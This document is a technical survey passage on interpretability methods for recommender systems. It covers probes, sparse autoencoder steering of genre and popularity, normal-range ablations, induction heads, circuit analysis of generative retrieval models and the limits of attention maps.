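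Some of this information also appears in the recommendations. Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, trained a logistic regression on only each user's list of 50 recommendations. It beat the most-common-label baseline for every attribute they tried, including age, occupation and location, although the signal was weak. This held even when the recommender had never received the attribute. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports 64.8% accuracy for gender on a set of music listeners, but this figure means little without the share of the more common gender.

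A probe for a film's genre needs a different caution, which depends on where the item vectors come from. Beková and Alves (*Encoded but Exposed*, 2026) tested vectors that language models produced from plot descriptions, much like the content vectors behind semantic IDs. They tried to identify each film by embedding a list of candidate titles with the same model and ranking them by cosine similarity to the film's vector. With 5,000 candidates, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.69 to 0.88, depending on the language model (1 means that the right title always came first). Removing names and other identifying details from the descriptions lowered it to 0.06 to 0.09, but it was still 0.32 to 0.37 when they matched the vectors to separately written descriptions instead of titles.

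When item vectors contain text information that identifies a film, a probe can use it to predict the film's genre, so the probe's success is little evidence of what the recommender has learned. SASRec doesn't have this problem because its item vectors contain no text information.

### Genre probes against SAE features

Klenitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on GPTRec's hidden states. The probes had an average correlation of 0.7 with genre, compared with 0.44 for the best SAE features. This gap is unsurprising because the probes learned from the genre labels and the SAE did not. The probes' score would be easier to interpret if compared with the score of probes trained on randomly labelled films, because the hidden state after one block still contains much of the current film's embedding.

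The probes' advantage over the SAE features mostly disappeared when the researchers used both to steer GPTRec. They scaled the directions to comparable size, added each direction to the hidden states and measured how much of the target genre the model recommended. The SAE features worked about as well as the probes for science fiction, action and fantasy, worse for children's films and better for westerns.

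A simple example shows how a direction can be better for reading than for steering. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are

x₁ = g + v and x₂ = v

where g is a user's taste for horror and v is viewing volume. The best probe has the weights (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = g exactly. Adding α times those weights to the hidden state raises x₁ by α and lowers x₂ by α. The altered state now corresponds to a taste of g + 2α and a volume of v − α, so the intervention has changed volume as well. The direction (1, 0) is a poorer detector, since x₁ mixes taste with volume, but adding it changes only taste. An SAE that found this direction would score lower as a detector and steer more cleanly. Whether this explains the GPTRec result is unknown.

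Studies of language models have also found that SAEs offer little advantage in detecting known concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE activations and on ordinary hidden states for 113 labelled datasets. They also tested conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce or noisy labels. The SAE classifiers performed better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. In the same year, a Google DeepMind team reported that plain linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAE-based ones, especially on data unlike the training data.

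Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). They accept the negative results but argue that those results concern a task for which SAEs are the wrong tool. Their distinction is fair and suits recommenders. A platform with survey answers about loss of control should start with a probe, while one without them can use an SAE to look for candidate patterns.

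### A direction that moved the probe and not the rankings

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, tested whether a direction that can be read from a model's hidden states affects its recommendations. Their recommender is a fine-tuned language model, not a sequential recommender. It predicts a user's rating of a film, from 1 to 5, using a written profile of the user's tastes and the film's title and description. The design is attractive because people could edit their own profiles.

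The researchers first labelled 1,500 users by the genre that dominated their reviews (romance, crime or action) and trained a linear probe on the model's final hidden states. The probe was right 44.9% of the time, while always answering "romance" would have scored 53.0%. It did beat the same probe with shuffled labels, which scored 40.6%, so a researcher who had run only that control might have reported a success.

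For steering, they took the difference d between the mean hidden states for crime and for romance. The model's last step is linear, ŷ = w·h + b, so adding αd to the final hidden state h would change every film's predicted rating by the same amount, α(w·d), and leave the rankings unchanged. They therefore added d to the profile's positions in earlier blocks, where attention could still combine the profile with the film's description.

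At block 6, the probe's probability for crime rose from 0.064 to 1.000. The average predicted rating of crime films fell slightly, from 3.999 to 3.984, when it should have risen, and their average rank among 330 films barely changed, from 176.9 to 176.8. Steering at blocks 2 and 9 gave the same result. Mamie and van den Bergh acknowledge that the change in the probe's output was partly guaranteed, because they had added the difference that the probe reads. The nearly unchanged rankings are therefore more informative than the change in the probe's output.

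Editing the profile's text had little more effect. Changing the preference from romantic comedies to crime and mystery raised predicted ratings by 0.07 on average, with no significant difference between genres.

Further tests suggest that the model barely personalised its rankings, which left little to steer. For each of 200 users, the researchers had the model rank one film the user had liked among 99 the user had never reviewed. The model placed the liked film at the 51st percentile on average, compared with the 50th by chance. Ranking films by popularity placed it at the 70th, and a matrix factorisation model trained to rank films placed it at the 81st. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the result to the training objective. The model was trained only on ratings of films that people had chosen to review, and it could predict those ratings fairly well from how generous the user was and how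 well liked the film was, without matching users to films.

This limits how far the result applies to sequential recommenders, which must match items to users to pick the next item from a whole catalogue. Klenitskiy and colleagues' steering results show that changing some readable directions in such models changes the recommendations. The result still shows that a probe can respond completely to a change that has almost no effect on the ranking. A probe that finds gambling problems in a hidden state would therefore not establish that the recommender exploits them.

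Training a model without the information also doesn't show whether the original model used it, because the retrained model is a different one. Sakhno and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged their embeddings from encoding transaction amounts. The amounts became much harder to recover (R² fell by 22 percentage points), while the accuracy of predicting which customers would leave fell by only 1–2%. A network can evidently make these predictions almost as well with much less of this information, but the original may still have relied on it.

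In SASRec, the weights partly show how a direction d would affect recommendations. Adding αd to the final vector h changes the score of item i by α(d·eᵢ), which differs between items, unlike the uniform shift in the rating model. The ranking stays the same only if d·eᵢ is nearly equal across the catalogue. A researcher who has found a direction for parenthood, or for loss of control, can therefore list the items with the highest and lowest values of d·eᵢ to see which ones it would move up or down. This calculation works only for the final vector, and it assumes that the trait really varies along d, which may not be true if d comes from a probe's weights.

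## Steering and switching off features

Researchers have to change the hidden state to test whether recommendations depend on what a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in it. Most published experiments of this kind on recommenders have tried to change the genre or popularity of the recommended items.

### Two ways to change a hidden state

To steer with an SAE, a researcher pauses the model at one layer and encodes the hidden state x as a list of activations z. The researcher then sets one activation zⱼ to a chosen value a, decodes the list, and lets the remaining layers process the result. Because the decoder is linear, the new hidden state is

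x* = x̂ + (a − zⱼ)dⱼ

where x̂ is the SAE's ordinary reconstruction of x and dⱼ is the feature's column in the decoder.

Adding a direction directly to x avoids the SAE's reconstruction error. A researcher can also combine the two methods by adding (a − zⱼ)dⱼ to the original x.

Setting a value and adding a direction also affect users differently. Suppose one viewer has a science-fiction activation of 0.5 and another has 1.8. Setting the feature to 2 raises the first viewer's activation by 1.5 and the second's by only 0.2, so both end up with the same activation. Adding 1.5 times the feature's column moves both viewers by the same amount and preserves the difference between them.

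### Turning science fiction up and down

Klenitskiy and colleagues set SAE features to fixed values after the first of GPTRec's three blocks. In one example, the original recommendations for user 3634 in the MovieLens data were mostly action films and thrillers. With the science-fiction feature set to 2, the list kept several of those films and gained several science-fiction titles. At 5, a value higher than almost any in the real data, every film was science fiction. Many were also action films or thrillers, so the model had not just switched to a standard science-fiction list.

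User 1410's list originally consisted of science fiction films. Setting the feature to 0 removed some of them, and setting it to −2 removed them all, while action, adventure and thriller films remained. The value −2 never occurs naturally, because ReLU keeps activations at zero or above. It moves the hidden state further back along the feature's direction than switching the feature off would.

The researchers then tested features for action, children's films, fantasy, science fiction and westerns on all test users. They set each feature's value at the last position to each whole number from −10 to 10 in turn and measured the average share of each genre in the top ten recommendations. The target genre's share rose steadily with the feature's value, from close to zero at the negative end to very high at the positive end.

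Raising a feature often changed how much the model recommended related genres too. Raising the fantasy feature led to more adventure films, and raising the children's feature led to fewer dramas, thrillers and crime films. Raising the western feature increased only westerns. In the music data, raising the rap feature also increased hip-hop, and raising the metal feature also increased rock. These side effects mostly match the genres each feature correlates with, which is some evidence that the features are named correctly. They also mean that a listener who asked for more metal would get a somewhat different mix of other genres.

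With values between −2 and 2, NDCG@10 and coverage (the share of the catalogue that appears in anyone's recommendations) each fell by less than 10% in most cases. Values above 5 or below −5 could cause large losses. Strong suppression does as much damage as strong promotion because removing one genre fills the list with dissimilar ones. The limits of 2 and 5 do not apply generally, since the scale of activations differs between features and would differ in another SAE.

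In the same experiment on BERT4Rec, raising the "western" feature greatly increased the share of war films and barely affected westerns. The feature was the best match for westerns among the 2,048, but its correlation with the genre was only 0.16. Klenitskiy and colleagues conclude that it is really a war feature and that the SAE had learned no useful feature for westerns. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of language models, addresses such mislabelling by labelling SAE features according to their effects on the output, and reports that steering them then came close to the effect of prompting the model for the same concept. This approach suits recommenders well because a researcher can count the genres in the steered lists without a language model to judge them.

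### Finding popularity features with invented users

Recommenders tend to show popular items too often, which leaves most of the catalogue with little exposure. *Opening the Black Box* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2025) introduces PopSteer, a method for finding and adjusting SAE features that contribute to this bias. PopSteer works on SASRec's final user vector h.

Popularity has no label in a user's history, so the researchers made artificial users. They took real histories and replaced every item with a random popular one, then made a second set with random unpopular ones. For each SAE feature j they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between its average activations in the two groups divided by their pooled standard deviation:

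dⱼ = (mean for popular − mean for unpopular) / pooled standard deviation

(This dⱼ is a single number, not the decoder column above.) PopSteer lowers features with a positive score and raises those with a negative one. It changes each feature by wⱼσⱼ, where σⱼ is the feature's standard deviation and wⱼ is larger for features with more extreme scores.

On MovieLens 1M, steering with PopSteer reduced the Gini index of item exposure from 0.749 to 0.668, where 0 would mean that every item appears equally often. NDCG@10 fell by 5%. Random noise that lowered accuracy by about as much left the Gini index at 0.739. On Last.fm, steering reduced the index from 0.586 to 0.483 and accuracy fell by 3%, while noise did not reduce the index.

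Adjusting all 4,096 features gave the lowest Gini index in both cases. On MovieLens, adjusting only the 1,024 features with the most extreme scores barely changed the index (0.747), although on Last.fm the same number gave most of the improvement. The MovieLens result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few popularity features cause the bias. Under the 2025 equations, the method also adds the same vector to every user's reconstructed h. The SAE helps to build that vector, but the intervention is close to adding a single direction.

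Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) extended the method in *From Insight to Intervention* and tested it on MovieLens 1M, beer reviews from BeerAdvocate and restaurant reviews from Yelp. Each of the 409,600 artificial users now had 50 items drawn from either the most popular or the least popular 10% of the catalogue. The method adjusts activations before the SAE selects the largest ones, so the final change can differ between users.

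On MovieLens and BeerAdvocate, PopSteer balanced accuracy with even exposure better than six baselines, most of which rerank the model's list after it has scored the items. On Yelp, two baselines spread exposure more evenly but lost more accuracy. PopSteer also produced recommendations faster than every baseline except random selection.

The new control experiments are more informative about the features. One adds noise to the features PopSteer chose, and the other applies PopSteer's exact adjustments to randomly chosen features. Coverage here is the share of items that appear in at least five users' lists. The threshold is the size of Cohen's d above which PopSteer adjusts a feature.

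| Dataset | Threshold | Measure | PopSteer | Noise | Random features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens 1M | 1.0 | Coverage | 56.5% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| MovieLens 1M | 1.0 | Gini | 0.670 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| BeerAdvocate | 1.0 | Coverage | 29.4% | 21.3% | 24.1% |
| BeerAdvocate | 1.0 | Gini | 0.791 | 0.868 | 0.844 |
| Yelp | 1.0 | Coverage | 35.9% | 33.7% | 34.0% |
| Yelp | 1.0 | Gini | 0.814 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
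| Yelp | 1.5 | Coverage | 34.1% | 33.8% | 34.5% |
| Yelp | 1.5 | Gini | 0.825 | 0.826 | 0.823 |

The choice of features clearly matters on MovieLens and BeerAdvocate. Ahmadov and Mansoury describe PopSteer as consistently better on all three datasets, but random features did slightly better on both measures at the highest threshold on Yelp. The underlying recommender was very weak on Yelp, with an NDCG of 0.02, so there may have been little personalised structure to steer.

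Artificial users work for popularity because an extreme user is easy to describe. They could also help find other features that lack labels, if researchers can describe such users. Nobody can yet do that for compulsive use, and invented binge-watchers would mostly identify features for viewing volume.

### A different strength for each user

PopSteer moves everyone away from popular items, including people who like them. Schirmer and colleagues designed SPREE, their steering method at Amazon Music, to match each person's preference. SPREE adds a difference-in-means direction for popularity at the place in the network that a probe selects.

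To measure the mismatch for a user, SPREE takes the median popularity of the recommended items and finds the share of the user's history that falls below it. Suppose the median recommended film has 500 ratings and 70% of the films in someone's history have fewer. The mismatch is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which means that the recommendations are too popular for this person. If the share were 40%, the mismatch would be −0.1 and the recommendations would be too obscure. A linear model f learns to predict this number from the hidden state, and SPREE then computes

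x* = x + λ f(x) v

where v points towards obscure items and λ sets the overall strength. The sign of f(x) decides whether a user's recommendations become more obscure or more popular.

The researchers trained SASRec on Foursquare check-ins in Tokyo, two sets of MovieLens ratings, and beer ratings from RateBeer. They compared the full distribution of item popularity in each user's history with that of the top 100 recommendations. The table shows the change in the average mismatch between the two, using the largest steering strength that reduced NDCG@100 by at most 10%.

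| Dataset | SPREE | Same steering for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foursquare | −4% | +143% |
| MovieLens 1M | −16% | +106% |
| MovieLens 20M | −9% | −10% |
| RateBeer | −9% | – |

Setting the steering strength separately for each user avoided the harm that uniform steering did on Foursquare and MovieLens 1M, though the improvements were modest. On MovieLens 20M, uniform steering worked slightly better. The predictor of mismatch explained 64% of the variation between users on MovieLens 20M, 43% on MovieLens 1M and only about 20% on the other two datasets. Similarly, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several findings that a single fixed strength often works poorly across different inputs to language models.

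Uniform steering could do so much harm because the unsteered model's recommendations were not too popular overall. On three of the four datasets they were, if anything, more obscure than the items people had chosen. When Schirmer and colleagues ran PopSteer as a baseline, it made the match with users' tastes worse. This is compatible with PopSteer's success on MovieLens 1M, where Ahmadov and Mansoury measured how evenly items share exposure. Spreading exposure can take people further from what they like. Schirmer's version also used a smaller SAE than any in the 2026 PopSteer experiments, so it was not an exact replication.

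The probe usually selects the final user vector h, where steering adds a fixed popularity bonus or penalty, v·eᵢ, to the score of each item i, scaled by one number per user. PopSteer's changes to h also affect the scores only through dot products with the item vectors. These results establish that the item vectors encode popularity along a usable direction, but they give little evidence about how the transformer uses popularity when it computes h. Klenitskiy's intervention tests more of the model, because the change passes through two further blocks that could have cancelled it but did not.

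### A control panel for films

Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, built something closer to a tool for viewers. They placed an SAE inside two collaborative-filtering autoencoders, ELSA and MultVAE. These models compress the set of items a person has liked into one vector, then expand it into a score for every item. They ignore item order, so they are not sequential recommenders, but the compressed vector is a user embedding and the steering problem is much the same.

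The researchers trained on 12.4 million positive film ratings in MovieLens 25M and 33.6 million listening records in the Million Song Dataset. The steering experiments used films, with an SAE that had 8,192 features, up to 16 of them active at once. The researchers named the features with tags that MovieLens users had attached to films, such as "love story" or "David Lynch", but did not use the tags in training.

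Their steering rule blends a feature into the person's existing profile. It scales the activations so that they sum to one and computes

z* = (1 − α)z + α · (1 for the chosen feature, 0 elsewhere)

For example, steering towards "David Lynch" with α = 0.15 changes a profile of 0.6 film noir and 0.4 musicals to 0.51 noir, 0.34 musicals and 0.15 Lynch. If user embeddings are mixtures of behavioural modes, the new profile describes a plausible person with a new minor interest, whereas setting one activation to 10 does not produce a plausible profile.

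One user in the test had liked 33 films, and ELSA's default recommendations for this user were classic Hollywood films, musicals and film noir. With α = 0.15, boosting the "children" feature added *Toy Story*, and boosting "David Lynch" added *Mulholland Drive*. Boosting "love story" added *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which fit the user's existing tastes.

To test steering across all users, the researchers hid 20% of each person's films and found the tag that was most over-represented among the hidden films compared with the rest. They steered the model towards that tag, then measured how many recommendations had it and how many of the hidden films the model recommended. This test is fairer than steering everyone towards science fiction because it imitates a person who wants something slightly different from usual and knows what it is. A real system would have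 to get that information from the user.

For ELSA, mild steering with α = 0.1 produced relevant lists with more of the desired films. Steering worked better when the researchers matched a tag to the feature that best represented it than when they chose the feature whose activation was most unique to the tag. The second method could promote only part of the category.

For MultVAE, boosting the most representative feature failed completely because many tags led to the same feature. Boosting the most unique feature worked somewhat, but less well than in ELSA. Yet by one measure, MultVAE's features responded to tags more selectively than those of the other models tested. A feature that responds selectively to tags may therefore still work poorly for steering.

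Reconstruction explains part of the difference. ELSA compares vectors by their angle, and an SAE with 32 active features kept 94% of ELSA's accuracy. MultVAE also depends on the vectors' lengths and positions, and it lost more accuracy. The blending rule may have added to the problem, since rescaling the activations to sum to one changes the vector's length. Spišák and colleagues warn against assuming that SAE steering will work in every recommender.

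### Steerable is not the same as normally used

All these experiments provide causal evidence, but setting a feature to an extreme value does not show that the feature affects recommendations at the values it takes for real users.

Suppose an SAE on SASRec's final vector has a feature for poker videos. The feature's column has a dot product of 0.5 with the vector of one poker video and 0 with the vectors of all other items. The feature's activation is 0.8 for Anna and 0.1 for Ben. For both users, the video ranks tenth with a score of 3.0, and the eleventh item scores 2.8.

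Setting the feature to 10 raises the video's score by 4.6 for Anna and by 4.95 for Ben, which could take it to the top of both lists. By this test, the feature matters about equally for both. Setting it instead to 0.1, a common value among viewers with otherwise similar histories, lowers Anna's score by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, to 2.65, and the video leaves her top ten. Ben's list does not change. The feature was therefore helping to keep the video on Anna's list, while Ben was recommended it for other reasons.

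An ablation within normal ranges applies this second test to many people. The researcher takes histories that neither the model nor the SAE saw in training and finds users for whom the feature is active. For each of them, the researcher replaces the activation with one from a comparable user, who has watched about as much and has similar tastes but a lower activation. Adding only the difference to the original hidden state,

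x* = x + (z_other − zⱼ)dⱼ

keeps the reconstruction error out of the result. If the two activations are equal, the model's output stays exactly the same.

The researcher then compares the resulting change in the recommendations with the change from altering other features by equal amounts. Without that comparison, general damage to the hidden state could be mistaken for an effect specific to the feature. For example, in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of image models, switching off the most active SAE features sharply reduced classification accuracy, but removing the largest parts of almost any representation would probably do the same.

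If an SAE has split a pattern into five features, lowering one may leave the recommendations almost unchanged because of the other four, even if the model uses the pattern. Researchers should therefore also lower related features together, using combinations of activations that occur in real users.

Some existing experiments come close to this test. Klenitskiy and colleagues set user 1410's science-fiction feature to 0, a value that many viewers have, and some science-fiction films disappeared from the recommendations, which suggests that the feature had helped to put them there. Their sweep over all users also included 0, but they describe the results as trends across the whole range and do not say how much switching a feature off changed the lists from the unsteered ones.

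In 2025, Ahmadov and Mansoury found that switching off groups of popularity features made exposure more even, while switching off features for unpopular items made it less even. In 2026, they repeated the test with a gentler change, lowering each feature by one standard deviation, and the two groups again had opposite effects on all three datasets. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce opposite effects, so this is the best evidence so far that a recommender normally uses such features.

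The experiment still does not ensure that activations stay within normal ranges. Lowering an activation by one standard deviation can take it outside the usual range for a user whose value is already low, and lowering many features at once can create a combination that no real user has. Because the experiment measured the distribution of exposure over the whole catalogue, it also does not show which users' recommendations depended on the features.

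### No live test of steering so far

All these experiments used recorded histories, in which people made their choices without steering. If someone asks for more science fiction and gets a film they would have loved but never saw, NDCG counts it as a mistake. A fall in NDCG may therefore overstate how much steering harms recommendations for a person who wants the change. A stable score also does not show that anyone would be happier with the new list.

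The experiments also stop after one list of recommendations. On a platform, people would watch some of the steered recommendations, and those films would enter their histories and affect the next hidden state. An offline test with fixed histories cannot show whether a small push towards a genre would fade after a few sessions or reinforce itself.

There appears to be no published live test of feature steering in a recommender. Companies have tested sparse representations for other purposes. *SA-RSQ* (2026) describes a one-week experiment on 10% of the traffic of a food-delivery advertising platform, where adding sparse codes for items' text and images increased the click-through rate by 2.51%. The baseline had no such content features, and the figure is for the best of several configurations, without a confidence interval. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced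 Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) mentions an earlier online evaluation of sparse embeddings, compressed with an SAE, in a recommender with around 100 million items. Both tests show that sparse codes can run in a large live system, but the researchers did not turn a named feature up or down and measure how people responded.

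## Circuit analysis and attention studies

Unlike steering, circuit analysis aims to identify which parts of the model compute a feature from a person's history and which parts turn it into a recommendation. No published study appears to have mapped a complete circuit in a recommender, so the evidence comes from language models, a document search model and studies of what recommenders attend to.

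### Induction heads and repeat listening

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns in language models, are an obvious circuit to look for in recommenders because users repeat sequences too. Suppose someone plays "Blue in Green" and then "Naima" on Monday, and plays "Blue in Green" again on Thursday. An induction circuit would work in two steps. First, an attention head in one block copies the identity of the previous track into the position of Monday's "Naima". Then a head in a later block, at Thursday's "Blue in Green", matches that information, attends to "Naima" and raises its score. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a single block is not enough because the two positions share no information at first, so the second head would have nothing to match.

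In small language models, there is causal evidence that induction heads help the model use patterns in the current text. Barez and colleagues report that removing these heads damages that ability. The heads also appear abruptly during training, just as the ability improves sharply. The mechanism is more complex in larger models.

A recommender with such a circuit could continue a routine that only one person has. A recommender without it could still suggest "Naima" if many other listeners play it after "Blue in Green". Random sequences separate the two explanations, because they contain no popular transitions to remember. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) therefore defines the heads by their behaviour on a random sequence that appears twice in a row. Each head gets an induction score, which for items would be

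score = average over i of attention(second copy of item i → first copy of item i + 1)

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) computes this score on a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses a cutoff of 0.3 and counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary language models with 1.7 billion parameters. The score measures only where a head attends, so *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also measures how much the head's output raises the model's score for the correct token.

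Nobody appears to have published this test for a recommender. The result would probably depend on the training data. MovieLens has one rating per person and film, so its histories contain no repeats that would train a model to form an induction circuit. Listening histories would suit the test better. Researchers would also need to swap Monday's two tracks. If "Naima" scores just as high when it came before "Blue in Green", the model is favouring anything the person has played, regardless of order.

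Semantic IDs complicate the prediction because, if hundreds of tracks share their first code, a head that matches single codes will find many false matches. Language models have a similar problem with words that span several tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words. When they switched off the heads that copy single tokens, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. A generative recommender with its single-code heads switched off might suggest a similar track instead of the one the person usually plays next, but this is speculation.

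A recommender could have a working induction circuit and still fail to recommend the repeated item. In *To Copy, or not to Copy*, Chang, Agarwal and McCallum (2023) traced part of the difficulty with repeats to the output layer, where a single hidden state has to score every item. Suppose a listener alternates between two songs with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A hidden state of (1, 1) gives each a score of 1, but gives an unplayed song at (0.7, 0.7) a score of 1.4. A more flexible output layer raised the NDCG@10 of GRU4Rec, an older recurrent recommender, by an average of 10% on five datasets with repeated items and 24% on seven datasets without repeats, where the model has to learn to exclude items the person has already had.

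*Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance* (2026), the closest thing to a mechanistic study of SASRec, reports that on sparse datasets, shuffling every item in each history except the last made little difference to accuracy, while shuffling the last item as well caused a sharp drop. The title attributes this reliance on the last item to the residual stream, which carries that item's embedding directly to the final vector. An induction circuit depends on the order of earlier items, so it can't be contributing much to accuracy on those datasets.

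### Document retrieval, stage by stage

Circuit methods reached search models before recommenders. In 2024, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff applied activation patching to a neural ranking model, which scores how well a document matches a query. In 2025, *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* extended this kind of analysis to language models that judge relevance.

*Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models* (Reusch and Belinkov, 2025) is the study closest to generative recommendation. It examines models that take a question and generate the identifier of a document that answers it, much as TIGER takes a history and generates an item's codes. Each model has an encoder that processes the question and a decoder that produces the identifier. Every document has a unique single-token identifier, so the decoder takes only one step.

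Reusch and Belinkov first tested whether the model's encoder or decoder stores the documents. They trained four extra models, leaving ten documents out of each one's training data, and attached the encoders to the decoder of a model trained on all the documents. These hybrids still ranked the right document first for seven or eight of the ten omitted documents. Even with an encoder that had no retrieval training, the right document still ranked first for most queries that the full model had answered correctly. The decoder must therefore store most of the model's information about particular documents.

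The decoder has 24 layers, each with self-attention, cross-attention (which reads the encoder's output) and a feed-forward network. The researchers divided the layers into three stages. For one type of component at a time, they either removed its output throughout a stage or replaced it with its average over correctly answered queries. If removal hurts performance but averaging does not, the component matters but does much the same thing for every query. The table shows how often each intervention moved the right document out of first place in the model trained on the largest collection.

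| Component | Intervention | Layers 0–6 | Layers 7–17 | Layers 18–23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-attention | removed | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| Self-attention | averaged | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| Feed-forward | removed | 34% | 30% | 99% |
| Feed-forward | averaged | 3% | 17% | 71% |
| Cross-attention | removed | 16% | 51% | 42% |
| Cross-attention | averaged | 16% | 53% | 51% |

In the first stage, which Reusch and Belinkov call priming, the feed-forward networks prepare the hidden state in nearly the same way for every query. The difference between removing these networks and replacing their outputs with averages is even larger in the model trained on 10,000 documents, where removal lost the correct result for 93% of queries and averaging did so for under 1%.

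In the second, bridging stage, cross-attention brings in the content of the question. The words in the model's vocabulary closest to the heads' outputs included words related to the query. For "who wrote the harry potter books", one head's output was closest to words such as "about" and "written", and another's to "books" and "authors". Document identifiers almost never appeared among the top words.

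The feed-forward networks of the last stage, called interaction, turn this information into a document identifier. Replacing these networks' outputs with those of the language model before retrieval training moved the correct document out of first place for 74% to 93% of queries. Replacing any other component's outputs had a much smaller effect, so most of the learning about documents probably took place in these networks.

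As a final test, they kept only the cross-attention of the last two stages and the feed-forward networks of the last stage, replaced the earlier feed-forward networks with averages, and removed everything else. With about a third of its components active, each model ranked the right document first 78% to 94% as often as before.

This analysis maps large regions of the model rather than a circuit of individual heads. Changing one component in one layer had no visible effect, possibly because other layers compensated, so the researchers had to patch whole stages. The small role of self-attention follows from the design, since a decoder with only one position can attend only to itself.

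The method carries over well to item recommendation. TIGER has the same kinds of component, and comparing the effects of removing and averaging them could separate those that treat all users alike, such as by favouring popular items, from those that respond to the individual history. The three stages are a reasonable hypothesis for TIGER, but they depend on details of the retrieval models that TIGER doesn't share. Those models started from a language model, and their components pass information through directions that resemble words, which a recommender trained only on item codes doesn't have. TIGER also generates several codes per item, so its decoder's self-attention can attend to earlier codes.

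Reusch and Belinkov analysed only the queries that a model had answered correctly. That works for questions with a known answer. In a recommender, the same filter would keep only the small share of users whose exact next item the model predicts, and these users probably have the most predictable habits.

### What attention maps can show

Attention weights are much easier to obtain than patching results, and most published work on the internals of generative recommenders relies on them. *Rethinking Item Tokenization in Generative Recommenders* (Miao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much attention TIGER's encoder gives to relations within an item. If each item has four codes, a history of seven films becomes 28 tokens, and the encoder has to combine each group of four before it can compare films. The researchers argue that this uses up capacity the model needs for relations between items.

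The proposed remedy merges codes that often occur together into a single token, as language-model tokenizers do with common letter sequences, and adds training examples of frequent transitions between types of item. Attention within items fell and recommendations improved on all three datasets. However, merging two codes removes a pair of tokens that could have attended to each other, so some of the fall is automatic. Some attention within items is also unavoidable. An encoder that spread its attention evenly over 28 tokens would give about a tenth of it to the other three codes of the same item.

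On Yelp, merging codes raised NDCG@10 from 0.0205 to 0.0219, but a control that merged random neighbouring codes to the same lengths lowered it to 0.0182. Shorter histories alone therefore do not explain the improvement. The experiment also does not establish that freed attention explains it, because Miao and colleagues never changed the attention weights directly.

Song and colleagues published attention heatmaps for Meituan's shared model, which serves a homepage of restaurants, a food page and a page of coupon packages. In these examples, the model uses history from the whole platform when scoring candidates on all three pages. It gives more weight to homepage and coupon-page history than to food-page history for candidates on the homepage and coupon page, but favours food-page history for candidates on the food page. This suggests that the model distinguishes between the services. Heatmaps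 of a few chosen users cannot establish how common the pattern is, or whether a coupon recommendation would change if the model ignored someone's food orders.

*Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) uses attention to decide which heads matter in a recommender built on a language model. It scores each head by how often its strongest attention falls on the text that the model then repeats. A small subset of heads accounts for most of these cases.

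Attention weights are not causal evidence, because they describe how much a head reads from a position and not what the reading does to the output. In the film example from the start, *Midsommar* is at (1.5, 0.5) and *Toy Story* at (−1, 1), so a vector added to h changes the gap between their scores by its dot product with (2.5, −0.5). Suppose a head in the last block gives a weight of 0.9 to *Alien*, whose value vector is (0.1, 0.5), and 0.1 to *The Thing*, whose value vector is (2, 0). Leaving aside the later steps in the block, the contributions are

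*Alien*: 0.9 × (0.25 − 0.25) = 0

*The Thing*: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The heatmap would show the head attending mainly to *Alien*, although its whole effect on this comparison comes from *The Thing*. In deeper layers, the position labelled *Hereditary* also contains information from earlier films, so attention to that position is not necessarily attention to that film. The residual stream also carries the last item's embedding forward without attention, which no heatmap shows.

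### Remembered transitions

Another way to learn about a model's mechanism is to sort test cases by what the model would need to get them right. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for SASRec and TIGER. A case counts as memorisation if someone in the training data went directly from the user's last item to the correct next item. It counts as generalisation if nobody did, but the training data contain a related pattern, such as the reverse transition or two transitions that link the items through a third.

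The table shows NDCG@10 for both kinds of case. Between 1% and 12% of cases on each dataset fit neither definition, and both models scored almost zero on them.

| Dataset | Share memorisable | SASRec, memorisation | TIGER, memorisation | SASRec, generalisation | TIGER, generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports | 5% | 0.282 | 0.166 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Beauty | 9% | 0.379 | 0.246 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
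| Science | 4% | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Music | 7% | 0.197 | 0.202 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| Office | 4% | 0.241 | 0.272 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Steam | 37% | 0.386 | 0.389 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Yelp | 4% | 0.249 | 0.140 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

The paper summarises this as SASRec memorising and TIGER generalising. The claim about TIGER holds on every dataset except Yelp. The claim about SASRec is weaker, since SASRec has a large lead on memorisable cases in only three datasets and trails TIGER in three others. Both models do far better when they can rely on a transition someone has already made.

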